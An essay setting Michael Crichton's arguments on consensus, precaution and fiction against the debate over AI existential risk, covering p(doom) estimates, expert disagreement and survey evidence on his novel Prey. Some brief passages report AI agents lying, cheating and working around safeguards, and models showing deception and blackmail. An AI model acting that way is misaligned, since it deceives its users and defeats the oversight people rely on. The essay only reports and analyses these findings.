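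Published estimates vary widely, as Crichton would have expected. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts it at 10 to 25 percent, and Yann LeCun puts it far below the chance of a nuclear holocaust. They aren't all estimating the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A commenter on The Limestack quoted a study in which forecasters worried about AI put the chance of bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and skeptical forecasters put it at 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

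Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, conceded this in 2026, when he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and offering a gut feeling. His own figure is 10 to 20 percent, though he has also said that his independent assessment is above 50 percent. He presumably arrives at the lower figure by taking into account the views of colleagues who worry less.

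Hinton's candor doesn't make the estimates meaningless. In an earlier interview, reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that the chance of AI taking over is very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99 percent. That range is very wide, but it excludes zero, and a 1 percent chance of losing control of the world would be a serious matter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figure misleads people outside when they take it as a measurement, like the failure rate of an aircraft.

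Some of the unknowns have also been resolved. Ajeya Cotra, who worries about AI catastrophe, recalls in *Science and speculation* (2026) that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents at all, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop. All three have happened. Cotra adds that there are now thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. These examples don't yield a p(doom), but they make some of the guesses testable.

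### Does expert agreement count?

Critics disputed Crichton's argument about consensus long before anyone applied it to AI. In January 2004, a historian's blog post on History News Network, *MORE CRICHTON OUT LOUD*, called "no such thing as consensus science" the worst line in the lecture and accused him of conflating two ideas. In 2011, Alden Griffith complained in Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'* that Crichton never defined consensus and wrote as if all science came down to clear, proven facts.

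When people who have checked the evidence separately reach the same conclusion, an outsider has a reason to believe it, though their agreement doesn't make it true. Crichton's novel *State of Fear* is a good test, since most of the climate scientists interviewed about it thought he was bending the data. The novel ridicules a 1988 forecast of warming by James Hansen of NASA as wildly wrong. Hansen objected that he had published three scenarios and that the novel used only the highest, which he had not considered the most likely. The planet has kept warming since then. A reader who knew no climate science would have done better to trust the scientists than Crichton.

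Crichton's attack on consensus also applies less to AI, because experts have reached no consensus on the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill us all, discuss this disagreement on the book's website in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* Of the three scientists who won the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the danger and LeCun dismisses it. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, which is more or less what Crichton wanted. They still give some weight to how many experts are worried, since their book opens with a statement that more than 300 AI scientists signed.

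Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the disagreement is a bad sign. Physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, so their confusion protected people from one. AI developers can build powerful systems without understanding how they work, so their confusion offers no such protection. This is a reason to be less sure that AI is safe, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove their thesis.

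Cotra concedes more. She calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative and wants governments to keep basing policy mostly on established science, because she expects looser standards to lead to things like vaccine bans. So she had some sympathy with *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay whose title fits Crichton's views. But she notes that Svante Arrhenius was speculating when he estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before scientists broadly agreed on it, and that he was right. With AI, there may not be that much time, and she fears that waiting for the usual standard of proof could be fatal.

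The history Crichton cites supports her position better than his. His heroes in the story of childbed fever, Alexander Gordon, Oliver Wendell Holmes and Ignaz Semmelweis, warned of a danger that most of their colleagues denied, and women died while the profession waited to be convinced. The three men had evidence from their patients, and nobody has such evidence for an AI catastrophe. Still, their story is an odd basis for a general suspicion of people who raise alarms.

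### Can precaution forbid itself?

Crichton doesn't mention the precautionary principle in either speech, but in the author's message in *State of Fear* he wrote that the principle, properly applied, forbids itself. He gave no proof, but a simple argument supports the claim. Restricting a technology might also cause grave harm, for example by delaying a cure. Nobody can prove that it won't, so a strict reading of the principle forbids the restriction too.

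In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen included "existential risk" and "Precautionary Principle" in a list of bad ideas in his manifesto on technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* criticized the manifesto. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* objected that proposed legislation would write a "tech-killing" principle into law. These are parallel arguments about the harms of caution. Hanania comes closer to Crichton's contradiction when he says that failing to build smarter machines could itself be an existential risk, because a superbug or a nuclear war that AI could have helped avoid might then wipe people out.

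The argument works only against the strict rule, which few people would defend once they saw that it forbids everything. People can still weigh a precaution like any other choice. Suppose a pause would do 1 percent as much harm as a catastrophe and would halve the chance of one. The pause would be worthwhile if that chance was above 2 percent. If the pause cut the chance by only a tenth, the threshold would be 10 percent. Deciding this way requires a view on whether p(doom) is above the threshold, but not an exact figure, and the effectiveness of the pause matters as much as the danger.

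Skeptics have a stronger case there. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people too often debate AI regulation without mentioning trade-offs, and gives the proposed global pause as an example. After allowing for the possibility that nothing would help, or that politics would block anything that might, Hanania estimates a 4 percent chance that AI is an existential risk people can do something about. He thinks that is high enough for some people to work on the problem, but he doesn't want them lobbying for government control of the industry.

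Michael Lind would rely mainly on existing law. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (September 2026) argues that governments should regulate the uses of AI in medicine, defense and other fields instead of treating it as one technology. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that companies are already liable for dangerous products. But in the passage he quotes, she also says that new efforts should go ahead alongside enforcement. Liability is suited to harms that leave a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay, so it is a poor way to address the risk of extinction.

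Crichton's distrust of forecasts also undermines assurances that AI will be safe. To show that nobody can foresee the world of 2100, he listed dozens of things that a New Yorker in 1900 could not have imagined, including antibiotics and the internet but also AIDS and plastic explosive. If the future is that unpredictable, nobody can promise that AI will be harmless or that it will be fatal. The same objection applies to Hanania's forecast that AI will be a massive boon if it doesn't destroy us.

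### Do the novels and the speeches conflict?

Berenson sees no conflict, because he thinks Crichton didn't trust science or scientists much. But in the Caltech lecture, Crichton said that science had largely fulfilled its promise and had been the great intellectual adventure of the age. He distrusted scientists who had something to promote, whether for investors, as in *Jurassic Park*, or for a cause, as in the lecture.

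Crichton's speeches conflict with *Jurassic Park* over whether to listen to specialists who predict disaster. In the novel, Malcolm predicts a disaster from a mathematical model, and everyone should have listened to him. In the speeches, a specialist who does the same is probably fooling himself. The conflict is slightly smaller because Malcolm predicts only that control will fail, not how or when, whereas the climate scientists gave temperatures for 2100. But an AI-risk advocate who says that people will lose control of superhuman AI, and declines to say how, is making Malcolm's kind of prediction, which Crichton the lecturer would have called untestable.

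His speeches and *Jurassic Park* also differ about what causes harm. In the 2005 talk on complexity, as Never Yet Melted quotes it, Crichton cited a United Nations report that the largest public health problem from the Chernobyl accident was psychological harm, which the report blamed on a lack of accurate information. He thought fear had hurt people, whereas no one in *Jurassic Park* is harmed by excessive fear of the dinosaurs.

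In both his novels and his speeches, Crichton distrusts anyone who claims to predict and control a complex system, whether it is Hammond with his island or an official with a plan for the climate. He puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to intervene. That position is consistent, and it is easy to apply when one side wants to act and the other doesn't. But AI companies are changing a complex system by building the technology, and a government that stopped them would be changing it too. Under Crichton's principle, both bear the burden of proof, so it gives no reason to favor one over the other.

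## Does fiction like his distort the discussion of AI risk?

A thriller is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, as people on both sides of the AI debate have said. It is harder to establish whether thrillers change what people believe. Researchers looked for such an effect after Crichton published *Prey*, his 2002 novel about swarms of microscopic robots, and found little sign that it had turned Americans against nanotechnology.

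### How reviewers received *Prey*

Reviewers connected the novel with an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He thought small groups could do enormous damage with these technologies because they would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, and because some of the products could copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

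*Be Afraid*, a December 2002 review in *Reason*, said that *Prey* "effectively fictionalizes" Joy's essay. It found practically no evidence that people rush into misusing powerful technologies. One of its examples was NASA, which built an elaborate quarantine for returning astronauts, unlike the scientists in *The Andromeda Strain*, who carelessly bring space microbes to Earth. That example partly supports Crichton, because the quarantine, which had inspired him, was a response to a hypothetical danger.

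The physicist Freeman Dyson reviewed *Prey* for The New York Review of Books in early 2003. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) described the review as a libertarian response to Crichton and Joy. Dyson showed that the swarms were physically impossible. Air slows small things more than large ones, so a flyer's top speed is roughly proportional to its length. A robot the size of a red blood cell could fly at most a tenth of an inch per second, but Crichton's swarms keep up with a running man, who moves about two thousand times as fast. The swarms also couldn't collect enough sunlight to power their flight.

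Dyson then said the technical details didn't matter. He thought the story was really about Julia, the executive who presses on with a risky technology because she can't face her company failing. He compared *Prey* to *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel about the extinction of humanity after a nuclear war. Dyson thought Shute got almost every detail wrong but truthfully told the world that nuclear war means death. He took Crichton's message to be that irresponsible use of biological knowledge also means death, and for the rest of the review he assumed this was true.

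He had just refuted the book's account of how the harm would happen, so the book gave him no reason to assume that. He had other reasons to worry about biology, such as the Soviet Union's secret weapons program. But he also said the danger was not in gadgets such as nanorobots or autonomous agents, so he was not endorsing the part of *Prey* that comes closest to AI.

Dyson feared biotechnology but did not accept Joy's remedies. He pointed out that biologists had stopped gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules, and that no serious health hazards had followed in twenty-five years. He opposed government censorship of research.

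### Did the novel frighten the public?

People who worked on nanotechnology expected Crichton's novel *Prey* to cause trouble for their field. *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you*, a 2003 review in Nanotechnology Now, compared the novel to a horror story about baseball in which the batter keeps killing the fans. The reviewer thought Crichton might succeed in scaring people, and cited a geneticist friend who believed *Jurassic Park* had set back public perception of genetic engineering by a decade. The review gave no other evidence for that estimate.

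In *Let Us Prey*, the historian McCray (2013) recalls that people at meetings on nanotechnology and society in 2005 and 2006 regularly talked over coffee about how a film of *Prey* might affect public opinion. He had seen the novel's influence at home. His father, who had apparently borrowed his copy, explained nanotechnology as tiny machines that "might take over."

The best evidence comes from Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie's 2004 telephone survey of a representative sample of 1,536 American adults. According to Flagg's *Nanotechnology and the Public* (2005), 8 percent of respondents had read *Prey* or talked about it, and doing so did not significantly predict how they weighed the risks of nanotechnology against its benefits. Asked which of five risks was the most important to avoid, 32 percent chose the loss of personal privacy, while the fewest chose the uncontrollable spread of nanorobots.

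McCray instead says the survey found that *Prey* had made people more positive about nanotechnology. The two accounts conflict, but neither suggests that the novel frightened people. A single survey also can't show that the book changed anyone's views, since people who like technology may be more likely to read a novel about it.

Eight percent of the sample is only about 120 people. Percentages for that group have a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The Washington Times (2004) took the survey's ranking of risks to mean that few Americans feared Crichton's swarms, but respondents could choose only one risk as the most important, so some who chose surveillance may also have feared swarms.

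Other evidence supports this. In a separate 2004 survey of 706 adults that Flagg reviews, 16 percent agreed that nanotechnology might lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots, while 60 percent agreed that it might lead to a loss of privacy. A study of Amazon purchases found no direct link between buying *Prey* and buying any nonfiction book, so the novel doesn't seem to have led many readers to learn more.

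*Public Perception*, a chapter on attitudes to nanotechnology, calls the "Drexler-Joy-Crichton" scenarios a sideshow and argues that the public is "just not that naive." Eric Drexler was the engineer whose ideas about self-replicating machines Crichton borrowed. *Public Perception* adds that people interested in science fiction also tend to be interested in science. Later researchers mostly studied other influences on public attitudes. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley 2010) found that trust and general attitudes toward science were among the main predictors of people's views, and its table of the variables researchers had tested doesn't include fiction.

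*Prey* may have had more influence on officials than on the public. McCray says scientists and science managers responded to the alarm that Joy, Crichton and others had stoked by supporting research on the social effects of nanotechnology, and the National Science Foundation funded two centers for it. He thinks saying the novel caused this would overstate the case.

### Why a story isn't evidence

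In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence," Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk advocate who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to arguing from stories. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often responded first with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that a storyteller has to decide what happens, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know." He also thought that a film can influence even people who know it is invented, because they start from what it shows and don't adjust enough.

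The usual rule for changing one's mind in response to evidence shows what is wrong with fictional evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

A thriller writer will supply a disaster whether the real danger is large, small or nonexistent. A story like *Prey* is therefore about as likely to be written if AI is dangerous as if it is not, so it should not change a reader's estimate of the risk. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe before reading the book should still think so afterward, unless it contained an argument or a fact that was new to them.

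Reason's reviewer suggested that Crichton could have made *Jurassic Park* just as terrifying if the villains had been radicals who wanted to kill the dinosaurs. Two years later he published *State of Fear*, in which the villains are environmentalists. A reader who treated both that novel and *Prey* as evidence would conclude that people worry too little about new technology and too much about its side effects. Crichton could make either threat exciting, and he had admitted in Chicago that he leaned toward danger for the sake of the story.

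A second problem is that vivid details may make a story seem more likely to readers, even though each one makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a company will lose control of a self-replicating machine, and a 1 in 10 chance that such a machine would learn to imitate people. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000. Readers may also neglect less dramatic dangers, such as a gradual loss of privacy.

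"AI 2027," the scenario that Pinker attacked, is a harder case because its writers meant it as a forecast. They had a reason to choose plausible events over exciting ones, and their choices are some evidence of what they believe. But it is one detailed path among many, and a reader should judge it by the arguments behind each step rather than by how well the steps fit together as a story.

### Complaints about science fiction in the AI debate

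In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei objects mainly to the tone of some warnings about AI. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions even though the danger was closer than in 2023. He offers no evidence that the language was to blame, and the money to be made from AI could explain much of the political change.

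Amodei draws on science fiction himself. His essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He uses the scene to introduce a question, then argues for his answer on other grounds.

Amodei also suggests that fiction might affect AI directly. Developers train AI models on text that includes many stories about machines rebelling against people, and a model could pick up expectations about its own behavior from them. If he is right, such stories could increase the danger without changing readers' opinions. He presents this as one of several possibilities, and it remains a hypothesis for researchers to test.

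In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Cal Newport criticizes the AI companies. He thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, and that talk of AI systems programming better versions of themselves lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without engaging with the technical details. This criticism is too sweeping. Amodei does give details, including that AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and is already speeding up work on the next generation of models. He has an interest in the company's success, but people can check these claims.

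Newport also argues, more convincingly, that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. His example is a series of hacking attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which he blames on reckless experiments at OpenAI. If he is right, grand stories about AI most impair the judgment of the people building it.

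The historian Jill Lepore makes a similar complaint in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, a 2026 Scientific American interview. She says that technology leaders read Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov but not Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. She borrows Chiang's reading of the story in which a robot told to make paper clips kills everyone who gets in its way. Chiang thinks that the modern corporation already pursues a goal that ruthlessly, and that there is no particular reason to expect robots to do the same unless corporations program them that way.

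Crichton would probably have liked the claim that fear of AI is a disguised fear of corporations, since he said that the real target of *Westworld* was corporate greed. But a fear that begins that way can still be correct about machines, and Amodei reports that AI models have shown deception and blackmail.

Lepore relies on fictional evidence herself. She says the machine in the stories always stops in the end because of natural limits, and she sees a chance of something similar in the resistance to data centers. Her better evidence is that voters across the United States have been removing officials who approved the centers.

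Neither Newport nor Lepore mentions Crichton in these pieces, and Amodei doesn't name him when criticizing the language of doom. Their arguments parallel a criticism of Crichton, but they are about science fiction in general. Newport has written about Crichton elsewhere, so he presumably could have used him as an example here.

### Do films and novels change views of AI?

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from movies or television shows, nearly as many as had learned about it from television reports. Only 13 percent mentioned using products that contained it. One American treated movies as evidence about AI, asking whether nobody watched them and warning that "It ALWAYS ends badly."

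These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the survey predates ChatGPT's release by more than three years. They also show where people heard about AI, but not how those sources affected them. Across the eight countries, 41 percent of the respondents who had heard of AI thought it could be either good or bad for society depending on what happens, so the films had not persuaded most of them that disaster was coming.

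More recent American research has tended to find that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more favorable to new technology, including AI. In an online survey of 1,015 adults in February 2024, frequent viewers were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and other differences. People who felt more immersed in what they watched were also more likely to think that such technology would arrive. If frightening stories made people hostile to technology, one would expect the opposite. But the survey can't establish which came first, because enthusiasm for technology may lead people to watch science fiction.

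Psychology offers reasons to expect some effect. *Learning From Fiction*, an article that applies research in cognitive and social psychology to emerging technologies, argues that fiction can influence which developments people think most likely and how they weigh risks against benefits. Yudkowsky worried about this distortion. To measure it for Crichton, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read *Prey* or an unrelated thriller, then ask both groups about AI immediately and again some weeks later.

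*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes experiments in which researchers simulate future technologies, assign participants to different versions of the future, and measure what they think and do. Researchers could use this method to study a question from *Prey*, such as whether people notice when a machine that imitates a colleague starts to steer their decisions. The results would show how people respond to the machine, but not how likely anyone is to build one. The paper acknowledges that serious doubts about validity have discouraged scientists from this kind of work, since people may behave differently once the technology is real.

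If fiction distorts experts' views of AI risk, it would have to do so through their assumptions about cause and effect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction risk and found that 82 percent of them reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what would cause what, and seldom over current facts.

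Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers on all topics left about a third of their causal assumptions unstated. A half-remembered film could supply such an assumption without anyone noticing. But the study doesn't trace where the assumptions came from, so it can't show that this happens.

### What stories can still do

Some critics make the opposite mistake and treat a risk as imaginary because it resembles a film. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that they often attack the plots of films instead of researchers' hypotheses. *The Terminator* is about a malevolent machine, whereas nearly all the serious accounts he reviewed were about machines that are indifferent to people. Writers imagined trips to the moon long before anyone went there, and a disaster is no more or less likely because someone has written a story about it.

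Eden also thought that some science fiction had greatly improved people's understanding of how AI might behave, and he preferred *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* to *The Terminator*. Crichton does fairly well by this standard. The first swarms in *Prey* hunt because they are running a program that Forman based on predators, in a setting he never intended it for, not because they hate anyone. Readers can learn from this that a machine can be harmful without a motive like revenge, even if they don't believe that nanorobots can fly.

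Stories can also show how an organization fails. Dyson found Julia credible because he recognized the pressure on her, a judgment that didn't depend on physics. A safety officer at an AI company could read *Prey* and ask who could stop a project if its manager needed it to succeed. That question is useful whether p(doom) is 1 percent or 50 percent.

Only evidence about real companies can show how often they behave like Xymos. Newport says that before the Hugging Face attacks, OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in a poorly secured environment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. The resemblance to Xymos's deliberate release of a swarm may help people understand what went wrong at OpenAI, but investigators would have learned just as much about the attacks without Crichton's novel.
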